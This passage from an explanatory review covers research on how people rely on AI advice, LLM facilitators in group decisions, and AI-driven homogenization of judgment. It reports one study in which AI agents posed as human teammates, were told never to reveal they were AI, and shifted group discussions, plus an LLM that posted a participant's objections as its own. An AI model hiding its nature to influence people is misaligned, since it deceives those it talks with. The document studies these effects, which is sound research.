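The 3.7% looks like a share of all questions, rather than of the questions where only an AI started with the right answer. The people or at least one AI started with the right answer on 80.5% of questions, including 37.9% where only an AI had it. The teams' final score of 81.4% appears to include 5.5% of questions where nobody had the right answer at first. Subtracting those leaves 75.9%, so the teams lost a right answer they started with on 4.6% of questions. The people kept 98% of their own right answers, so dropping the other 2% accounts for about 0.9 points. The remaining 3.7 points must be right AI answers that the teams turned down. Dividing 3.7 by 37.9 gives an underreliance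 rate of about 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that teams adopted right AI answers 94.4% of the time, which would make the rate 5.6%. By any of these figures, the teams used their AIs well and erred more often by ignoring good advice than by taking bad advice.

Part of the reason may be that quiz players often know when they don't know the answer. On about half the questions, people had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. Players can also sometimes recognize a right answer they couldn't have produced themselves.

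The teams did much worse when one AI repeated their mistake. When a team and one AI gave the same wrong answer but the right answer was also available, the team failed to switch 60.7% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 57.6%). When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up right answers more than 10% of the time.

Gor and colleagues attribute the 60.7% to confirmation bias, but a sensible habit could produce the same figure. Suppose one AI agrees with the team and the other disagrees on 100 questions, and the team is right on 80 while the dissenting AI is right on 15. A team that always keeps a confirmed answer would score 80, compared with 15 for always switching, yet its underreliance rate would be 100%. Whether the real teams gave confirmation too much weight depends on how often their confirmed answers were right, which the 60.7% does not measure.

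In another part of the game, the AIs could answer by themselves and teams could only decide whether to mute them. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, even though the same players slightly underused AI advice when they could inspect it.

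### When several AIs give advice

With a panel of AIs, researchers can vary how much the advisors agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people, 260 of whom were in the comparison of panels of one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Their first predictions were right 64% of the time on average.

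The advisors were decision trees, simple models that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o explained each tree's predictions in plain language. Language models with different strengths might affect people differently.

Advice from three AIs helped more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

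Agreement within the panel affected behaviour much more than the panel's size did. The next table gives both error rates for panels of three, counting the majority's answer as the advice.

| | Overreliance, all three agree | Overreliance, one dissents | Underreliance, all three agree | Underreliance, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
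| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

When one panel member dissented, people were about half as likely to follow a wrong majority, but they also rejected correct majorities far more often. On the income task, when people's first answer differed from the majority's, their final answer was right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one. The other two tasks showed similar drops, but these were not statistically significant.

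Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because these reduce the pressure to conform, but their results don't establish that showing them makes people more accurate. Dissent arose where the trees disagreed, probably on harder cases, and was not randomly assigned. A split majority also deserves less trust than a unanimous one. To isolate the effect of dissent, an experiment would have to show or hide a dissenting opinion on the same cases.

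Agreement among the AIs also affected people's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 6, confidence in income predictions rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice from three AIs and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. The other tasks showed the same pattern. With five AIs, one dissenting AI made no significant difference, while a three-to-two split lowered confidence on two of the three tasks and did not improve accuracy on any of them.

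In another experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on either kind of error.

### How much an agreeing AI should count

People are right to become more confident when AIs agree, but how much more confident they should be depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. They agree on 58% of questions, and their shared answer is right 84% of the time (49/58). If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, the 49% and the 9% rise by the same number of percentage points, so their shared answer is right less than 84% of the time.

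| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.39 | 57% | 17% | 77% |
| 0.77 | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The middle rows use average correlations that earlier studies found among language models. At a correlation of 0.77, hearing the same answer from a second model should raise a person's confidence by only 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for an independent model. The correlated models also agree on 90% of questions, compared with 58% for independent models, so people will see apparent confirmation most of the time.

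Tsuchiya and Baba trained all their trees on the same 500 cases, so some of the trees' errors probably overlapped. A seven-point confidence scale can't show whether participants allowed for this overlap.

### Ignoring the AI or overrating oneself

People can reject good AI advice because they underrate the AI or because they overrate their own information. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky separated these explanations in a fact-checking experiment.

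Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw this probability for every statement. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but there were large differences at some probabilities. When the AI put the probability near 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added information. When the AI put it below about 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy the AI.

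To find out why they didn't, the researchers ran a second stage in which participants saw the AI's probability for some statements but not others. The researchers could measure how informative people's own evidence was by comparing the answers given without the AI to the truth. They could use the other answers to determine how much weight people put on their own evidence and on the AI's probability.

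A simplified version of the model uses odds. If half of all statements are true and the two sources are independent,

final odds = (odds from own evidence)ᶜ × (odds from the AI)ᵇ.

An ideal reasoner has b = c = 1. Someone who neglects the AI has b below 1, and someone who overrates their own evidence has c above 1. For the fact-checkers, the estimates were b = 0.8 and c = 1.6.

A parallel study of radiologists produced very different weights, b = 0.26 and c = 0.87. Suppose a person's own evidence gives a statement a one-in-three chance of being true (odds of 1 to 2), and the AI gives it a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1).

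| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Resulting chance that it is true | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 60% | True |
| With the fact-checkers' weights | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% | False |
| With the radiologists' weights | 0.26 | 0.87 | 42% | False |

Both groups would overrule the AI here, and anyone who saw only their final decisions would take them for the same mistake.

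Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a more flexible model to calculate that removing the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The fact-checkers were also overconfident in the probabilities they stated, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

This seems to conflict with the logic-question experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people overrated the AI more than themselves, but the tasks differed in how much evidence of their own people had to overrate. People who pasted a logic question into ChatGPT often had little, while the fact-checkers had read a statement and perhaps looked it up.

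*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the radiology study, in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the average judgment of five chest specialists. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's output did not, even though the AI, a 2019 image classifier, was more accurate than 78% of them.

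The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it altogether. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, since even a slight move towards useful independent information should help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also treated the AI's information as separate from their own, although both had looked at the same X-ray. For example, if one shadow makes the odds of pneumonia 3 to 1, the right estimate is 75%, however many readers notice it. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, once for themselves and once for the AI, gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

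The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is still a guess, because there is only one study of each group, and the two studies used different tasks and AI systems. The difference matters for training, though, because the fact-checkers mainly needed to learn how often they were wrong, while the radiologists needed to learn how good the AI was and how much of its evidence they had already seen.

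### Remedies and both kinds of error

A warning that AI makes mistakes will probably reduce overreliance, but that doesn't make it a good remedy. If the AI is right in a share q of yes-or-no disagreements, the underreliance rate is u and the overreliance rate is o, then

share of disagreements settled correctly = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)(1 − o).

Suppose the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, underreliance (u) is 20% and overreliance (o) is 50%. People then settle 68% of disagreements correctly. If a warning makes them switch to the AI's answer half as often, whether or not it is right, they settle only 54% correctly, because underreliance rises from 20% to 60%. The warning would still look like a success if we measured only overreliance, which falls from 50% to 25%.

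Scepticism about AI advice does more harm as AI improves. If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the AI is right in about eight disagreements for every one in which the person is right. A one-point rise in underreliance then cancels out the benefit of about an eight-point fall in overreliance.

The next table brings together results from separate studies with different tasks, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

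| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with payment (Shaw and Nave) | 22 points lower | 5 points lower | Yes |
| Answering first (Gor; Tsuchiya and Baba) | No comparison | No comparison | No, everyone did |
| Explanations that cite clues (Gor and colleagues) | Not separated | People dropped wrong answers 12% more often | No |
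| AI's probability shown (Agarwal, fact-checking) | Not separated | Not separated | Yes, against no AI |

(Shaw and Nave's figures cover all the advice people consulted, not only advice that differed from a first answer.)

Of these remedies, feedback combined with payment has the best support, because both errors fell. It is not a complete cure, since the fact-checkers saw the truth after every statement and still gave the AI less influence than it deserved. A single result shows whether the AI was right that time, but not how much weight it should get when it states 75%.

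The quiz teams also seemed to learn from experience. When their two AIs disagreed, the teams' accuracy rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds. But the topics changed from round to round, so learning may not explain all of the improvement.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice is useful for measurement and gives a team evidence that the AI hasn't influenced. It could also make people defend their first answer. Everyone in the quiz and panel experiments answered first, so we can't tell from either experiment which effect is larger. A fair test would assign some people to answer first and others to see the advice immediately, then compare how well each group does with how well it could do without AI.

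Explanations help if they reveal whether the answer is right, and harm if they only make it more convincing. In the quiz tournaments, coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in the AI's explanation were among the best predictors that its answer was right. People were more likely to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both whether an answer was right and whether people chose it. Gor and colleagues note that they can't establish cause, because an AI may write better explanations for easier questions.

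Displaying an AI's confidence helps only if the scores reflect how likely its answers are to be right. One quiz question was which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When teams chose between answers by comparing confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time, partly because the AIs came from different developers and their scores were not on a common scale.

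The fact-checkers' AI was well calibrated, and seeing its probabilities raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A version with only three levels (24%, 57% and 81%) worked just as well, at 72.5%. But the comparison was with no AI at all, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from displaying uncertainty and how much a plain "true" or "false" would have achieved.

Letting the AI make some decisions alone raised accuracy more than any display did. Agarwal and colleagues let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining statements with its probability attached. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and was almost the same (74.7%) when the probability was hidden. This approach prevents people from misusing confident advice, but it can't be used where a person must make every decision.

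Interviewed for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring proposes training the AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, instead of trying to change its users. That would help with double counting, since people can safely treat advice that adds something new as separate evidence. An AI trained this way might be less accurate on its own.

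The 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper estimates how much a better model would help people. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly. Its true accuracy may be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they would classify 83.0% correctly, far above the 68.9% they managed unaided but below the AI alone. The best division of work would give people only 14% of the statements and reach 86.7%, 0.3 points more than letting the AI decide everything.

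## AI in group discussions and working teams

An AI adviser brings knowledge from outside the group. But sometimes the members already have all the facts they need between them, and no one member has enough to find the right answer. Psychologists reproduce this situation with a group task called a hidden profile, which members can solve only by sharing the facts that each holds privately.

### A hidden profile for three people

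In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, in areas such as publications and teaching, and the best candidate was the one with the most ratings of "exceptional". All three members saw four of each candidate's ratings, and each member also saw two that nobody else did. The table counts the exceptional ratings.

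| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ratings everyone saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First member's private ratings | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second member's private ratings | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third member's private ratings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first member sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, and so prefers A. Counting the same way, the second member prefers B and the third prefers C. If they voted without talking, each candidate would get one vote.

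Sharing only some of the facts can be worse than sharing none. If only the second member reveals their private ratings, the first member sees A and B tied at three exceptional ratings each and no longer has a reason to prefer A. The second member has good reason to switch to A only after hearing about all three of A's private exceptional ratings, two from the first member and one from the third.

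Groups tend to dwell on facts that everyone already has, partly by chance. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they hold, a fact that three people hold comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person holds. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, also attribute this to people assuming that others already know what they know. People also favour facts that support their own first choice. According to research that Córdova and colleagues cite, a fact is more persuasive when a second person confirms it, which nobody can do for a fact that only one person holds.

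Team members may share enough facts but not use them well. Westby and Riedl analysed 29 teams of five that pooled clues about an art theft in a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 66% of the participants named the right culprit. A statistical model that received the same clues and messages as each participant was right up to 77% of the time, though the researchers had tuned it on the same data. Simulated interventions raised the model's score to 82%, but no real team received them.

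### A facilitator that did not know the answer

Córdova and colleagues tested whether an LLM could help a group without supplying the answer. They put 414 people into 138 text-chat groups, with 46 groups in each of three conditions. In the first condition, groups had no AI. In the second, each member had an AI assistant whose messages only that member could see. In the third, one AI facilitator wrote to the whole group. Both kinds of AI used GPT-5, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

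After each new chat message, the system scored how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt someone who had said little, or play devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate other than the group's favourite. It wrote the highest-scoring kind of message if the score was above 70 out of 100. Nearly everyone received a summary and most people saw a devil's-advocate message, so the experiment can't show which technique helped. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had already used an LLM as a devil's advocate.

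The AI knew only the ratings that members mentioned in the chat. But the shared facilitator's instructions listed the kinds of information each member held privately, such as mentorship and teaching for one member, which would help it decide whom to ask about what. A facilitator in a real meeting often has no such list.

Without AI, 15 of the 46 groups (33%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. With private assistants, 26 groups (57%) did, and the same number did with a shared facilitator. Either improvement would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022).

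### More agreement or better judgment?

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. An AI could therefore raise the score by improving members' judgment or just by getting them to agree. Groups with AI did agree more often, with 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private assistants and 38 with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues report odds ratios for unanimity of 4.11 with private assistants and 4.75 with a shared facilitator.

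| Groups out of 46 | No AI | Private assistants | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were about as likely to be right with AI as without it. If the share of unanimous groups that were right had stayed at exactly 65%, the increase in unanimous groups alone would have raised the number of correct groups from 15 to 24 or 25, close to the actual 26. More groups were also unanimous and wrong. A manager therefore has little reason to trust a hiring panel's unanimous decision more because an AI facilitated the discussion.

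The payment rule also encouraged agreement. Members earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for the right candidate, so someone who still doubted the group's choice had nothing to gain by voting against it.

Counting majority votes would probably show a smaller improvement. Suppose that in half of the split groups, two of the three members voted for A. Then 26 or 27 groups would have been right without AI and about 30 with it, a gain of roughly 8 percentage points instead of 24.

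The facts that groups shared support a similar conclusion. On average, groups mentioned 1.7 private facts about candidate A without AI, 1.9 with private assistants and 2.3 with a shared facilitator. Only the difference between no AI and the shared facilitator was statistically significant. Córdova and colleagues also checked whether the facts each member had seen or heard by the end were enough to put A ahead. The next table shows how many groups voted unanimously for A, by the number of members who had enough evidence.

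| Members with enough evidence for A | No AI | Private assistants | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

A shared facilitator produced more groups in which at least two members had enough evidence (23, compared with 18). But if the 46 groups with a facilitator had turned evidence into correct votes at the same rates as groups without AI, only about 16 would have been right. For groups with private assistants, the figure is about 14. Almost all of the gain therefore came from how groups used their facts, not from having more of them.

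Some of that was probably better judgment. Half of the unaided groups in the bottom row failed to agree on A although most of their members had the evidence. A summary that lists each candidate's exceptional ratings makes those ratings easier to count. But in the top row, at least two people in every successful group voted for A without having facts that put A ahead. They may have sensibly deferred to a better-informed colleague, or just gone along with the group.

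Asking members privately how confident they were before and after the discussion would help separate these explanations. The experiment's closest measure was a survey item asking people how well they thought they had performed, and their answers did not differ significantly between conditions.

### When everyone starts with the same wrong favourite

A larger experiment found that an LLM facilitator led groups to share more facts but not to make better decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither type of facilitator received any facts about the cities.

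The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, counting one point for each fact in a city's favour and minus one for each fact against it. But each member's own set of facts made the runner-up look best.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts shared put the best city ahead | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
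| Group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. GPT-4o seems to have helped mainly by drawing in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing new. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants said this reminded them to share, but others felt singled out.

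The differences in final choices were not statistically significant. In every condition, groups chose the best city much less often than the facts they had shared supported it. Points for the original favourite were almost twice as strongly associated with the group's choice as points for the best city. Alsobay and colleagues can't establish why, but people who start with a favourite may keep interpreting new facts in ways that support it.

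In 254 of these 281 groups, every member reported the same group decision. At least 180 of those 254 groups had chosen a wrong city.

The two experiments differ in many ways that could explain their results. In the hiring task, one member started out preferring the right candidate, the rule for comparing candidates was explicit, and a correct answer earned a bonus. The city task had none of these features. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o. It chose when to step in and sometimes argued against the group's favourite, whereas GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and mostly collected facts.

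Alsobay and colleagues scored each group on the choice that a majority of its members reported, and most groups were unanimous, so getting members to agree could hardly have improved a group's score. If most of the gain in the hiring experiment came from agreement, the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Devil's advocates

An AI that challenges a group's early favourite will sometimes be challenging the right answer. Suppose the favourite is right 65% of the time. If a challenge persuades groups to switch from a wrong favourite to the right answer 30% of the time, and to abandon a right favourite 10% of the time, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points (0.35 × 30 − 0.65 × 10). If both rates are 20%, accuracy falls by 6 points. At this starting accuracy, dissent helps only if it persuades groups much more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

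Experiments on AI dissent have looked more at how group members feel than at whether the dissent improves decisions. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of four, with three members playing senior staff and one playing a junior. In one condition, an LLM questioned the majority's view after every eight turns. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the LLM, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. It mixed them with counterarguments it had generated so that the seniors couldn't tell whether a colleague had objected.

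The LLM's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction. When it relayed juniors' objections, the juniors took part more, but they were less satisfied and reported less psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished. Hiding the source of an objection was meant to protect them, but it also meant that the group never heard the objection as the junior's own.

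In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), some of the same researchers interviewed participants. One junior welcomed not being alone, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

Many working teams have to produce something, such as a product proposal, instead of choosing from a list. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Each participant spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as finding an idea for a new product or its packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without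 an AI tool based on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Every pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

Experts with business and technology backgrounds rated each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it or whether they had used AI. Solutions received more than three ratings each on average. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI, and the share of solutions rated in the top 10% overall.

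| | Solutions | Quality | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

AI clearly improved the work of individuals. Its effect on pairs was smaller, at 0.15 standard deviations, and not statistically significant (p = 0.24). For someone who already had the AI, adding a human colleague made almost no difference to average quality.

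Pairs with AI produced the most top-rated solutions, significantly more than individuals without AI. But they did not produce significantly more than pairs without AI (p = 0.19) or individuals with AI (p = 0.06), the comparisons that would isolate the benefit of adding AI or a colleague. The researchers had not planned their main analysis around top solutions, so this result needs repeating.

The experiment can't test for synergy because no solution came from the AI alone. This matters because the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many submissions. Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long as those by individuals without it. Among participants without AI, length did not predict quality, which suggests that the experts weren't just rewarding length. But their solutions were much shorter, so the check is not conclusive.

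The design has no nominal pairs either, in which two people work separately and the better solution is counted. If quality follows a bell curve and the company could always identify the better solution, that solution would be on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for one person, more than twice the gain from working as a pair. The real advantage would be smaller because some of the difference between ratings is error by the judges.

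AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague would otherwise bring. When working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. People whose main job was not product development gained almost nothing from working in a pair without AI (0.02 standard deviations), but they gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with it.

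Participants with AI produced better solutions but were less confident in them. After submitting, they were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%.

This contrasts with the puzzle experiments, where people with AI were more confident, but here the question was about ranking, which depends on how well everyone else does. Participants did not know that some of their colleagues were working without AI, so those who found the task easier with AI may have assumed that others did too. They could then think their own solution was very good and still not expect it to rank highly.

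AI users may have been worse at judging their own ideas, regardless of how confident they were overall. Everyone generated five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs using AI. Choosing at random would pick the highest-rated idea 20% of the time. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because AI had raised the quality of all five.

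Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI's praise may weaken critical judgment, or that people understand ideas less deeply when an AI has helped develop them. They did not test either explanation. The pattern resembles the results of the confidence experiments, in which AI improved people's answers but not their ability to tell which answers were correct.

### Teammates whom people did not recognize as AI

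*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people don't know they are working with AI, as the participants at Procter & Gamble did. In 572 chat groups of three, 905 people ranked items for survival in the cold, discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Some groups were entirely human. In the others, one or two members were AI agents with ordinary names, instructed to be either supportive or contrarian and never to reveal that they were AI. The researchers told participants about the deception afterwards.

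Participants identified 31% of their AI teammates as AI but also mistook 28% of their human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The agents still changed the discussions. One contrarian agent lowered a group's psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Raters who did not know which groups included AI also scored the quality of its discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower. One supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on psychological safety.

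To measure accuracy, Yan and colleagues had each person do the task alone before and after the discussion. In the survival task, the only one with an expert answer, people who had talked with one contrarian agent improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. On this task, at least, the discussions that felt less safe and looked worse to raters were followed by larger gains in accuracy.

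Disagreement may not explain those gains. People who had worked with two supportive agents also improved more than those in all-human groups (by 0.62), though there were only 29 of them. The survival exercise is several decades old, so the experts' ranking may have been in the AI's training data. In that case, both kinds of agent were giving good advice presented as a colleague's opinion.

The effects on psychological safety and discussion quality remained when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well people had detected the AI. They conclude that disclosure alone is not enough to control an AI's social influence. But they never told any group beforehand which members were AI, so their experiment can't show what disclosure would do. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the counterarguments came openly from a system and improved the atmosphere. People may find criticism less personal when they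 know it comes from a machine, although the two studies also differed in tone and in how often the AI spoke.

### Facilitator, adviser or member

The same model can act as a facilitator, an adviser or a member, and the main risks differ.

| Role | What the AI adds | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Gets members to share, organize and act on what they know | Agreement on a wrong answer, and members' attention when it interrupts |
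| Adviser | Knowledge or a second judgment that the group can accept or reject | Right answers that people give up for wrong advice |
| Member | Ideas and arguments throughout the discussion, and a voice in the consensus | Members' willingness to speak, and a clear view of how many people really agree |

A facilitator is limited by what people in the group know and are willing to say, whereas an adviser can correct an error that every member shares, as the AIs did for the expert quiz teams. But those teams also did worst when an AI repeated their mistake. A facilitator avoids this danger as long as it gives no opinion. Facilitators don't always manage this, because a devil's advocate has to argue for some option and a summary has to leave something out.

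An AI member makes it harder to tell how many independent opinions a group has, especially if another member runs on the same model. A group also can't rely on an AI member to defend an unpopular answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats on a logic puzzle with chats among small groups of LLMs. The LLMs moved towards each other's answers more readily than people did, and they more often failed to mention a choice that only one of them had initially made. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may behave differently.

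Better models would most directly improve AI advisers. In the hiring task, GPT-5 could have advised the group just by counting exceptional ratings if someone had given it all three members' information. The task was hard because that information was scattered, and in an organization with shared records an AI could often collect it without any discussion. Córdova and colleagues see facilitation as useful where privacy or distrust of AI prevents this. Facilitation may also help when people have to reach a joint decision, since half of the unaided groups could not agree on any candidate even though they could earn the bonus only by voting unanimously.

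## When shared AI makes people's judgments alike

When many people consult the same chatbot, their judgments can become more alike, even if they never talk to each other. Researchers call this homogenization, and it can happen while the typical person's answer gets better.

### Three guesses and an AI

The same three people guess 70, 100 and 145 when the truth is 100. Each then sees an AI's answer and moves halfway towards it. The table shows the results for three different AI answers.

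| | No AI | AI says 110 | AI says 102 | AI says 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final guesses | 70, 100, 145 | 90, 105, 127.5 | 86, 101, 123.5 | 80, 95, 117.5 |
| Average individual squared error | 975 | 294 | 250 | 244 |
| Variance | 950 | 237.5 | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Crowd's squared error | 25 | 56 | 12 | 6 |

When the AI's estimate is 110, the average individual squared error falls by 70%, but the crowd's squared error more than doubles because the mean moves from 105 to 107.5. Both errors fall when the AI's estimate is 102, and also when it is 90, although 90 is as far from the truth as 110. The crowd was guessing too high, so the AI's low estimate moves the mean closer to the truth.

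The variance drops by three quarters whatever the AI's answer is, so lower variance doesn't indicate whether the crowd has become more or less accurate.

People in the crowd would find it hard to notice the harm. Any AI answer between about 41 and 149 lowers the average individual squared error, but only answers between 85 and 105 lower the crowd's squared error. An AI that everyone consults is in the same position as the central person in the star-shaped networks that Becker and colleagues tested. In those networks, the mean became more accurate if the central person's guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

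### Why large crowds have more to lose

Suppose each person is typically off by 20, in a random direction, and an AI is typically off by 10. Their average squared errors are 400 and 100. If all these errors are independent, someone who wants the most accurate answer for themselves should give the AI's answer 80% of the weight and their own 20%, because the AI's average squared error is a quarter of theirs. The next table shows the expected squared error of the group's average.

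| People in the group | No AI | Everyone moves halfway to the AI | Everyone gives the AI 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 125 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 68 |
| 12 | 33 | 33 | 65 |
| 100 | 4 | 26 | 64 |

For one person, giving the AI 80% of the weight cuts the squared error from 400 to 80. When 100 people do the same, the squared error of their average rises from 4 to 64, because averaging cancels out their own mistakes but not the AI's, which is in every answer.

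A more accurate AI would change this. If all 100 people move halfway toward the AI's estimate, the crowd's estimate becomes more accurate as long as the AI's typical error is below about 3.5.

Real crowds also tend to share a bias, which makes them easier to improve. If the 100 people were all 10 too high on top of their random errors, the crowd's squared error would be 104 without the AI. Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate would reduce it to 51 if the AI's errors were unrelated to that bias, but only to 101 if the AI was also always 10 too high. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether AI models have the same biases as people.

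### The argument in four claims

The worry that AI homogenizes group judgment to its cost joins four claims:

1. People consult the same or similar models.
2. Those models give similar answers.
3. People move towards the answers.
4. The lost variety costs a group more than it gains from its members' better answers.

The first is hard to dispute. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026 and that several competitors have hundreds of millions. For the others, the evidence on ideas, which have no right answer, differs from the evidence on estimates, which do.

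### Stories written with AI ideas

The best-known early result comes from an online experiment in Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, which gave some writers of short stories access to story ideas from an LLM. In the published dataset, 600 people made 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. They found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

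Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI, but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories. The 100 estimators who each give the AI 80% of the weight face a similar dilemma.

Later experiments had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas. The effect was large (Hedges' g = −0.86).

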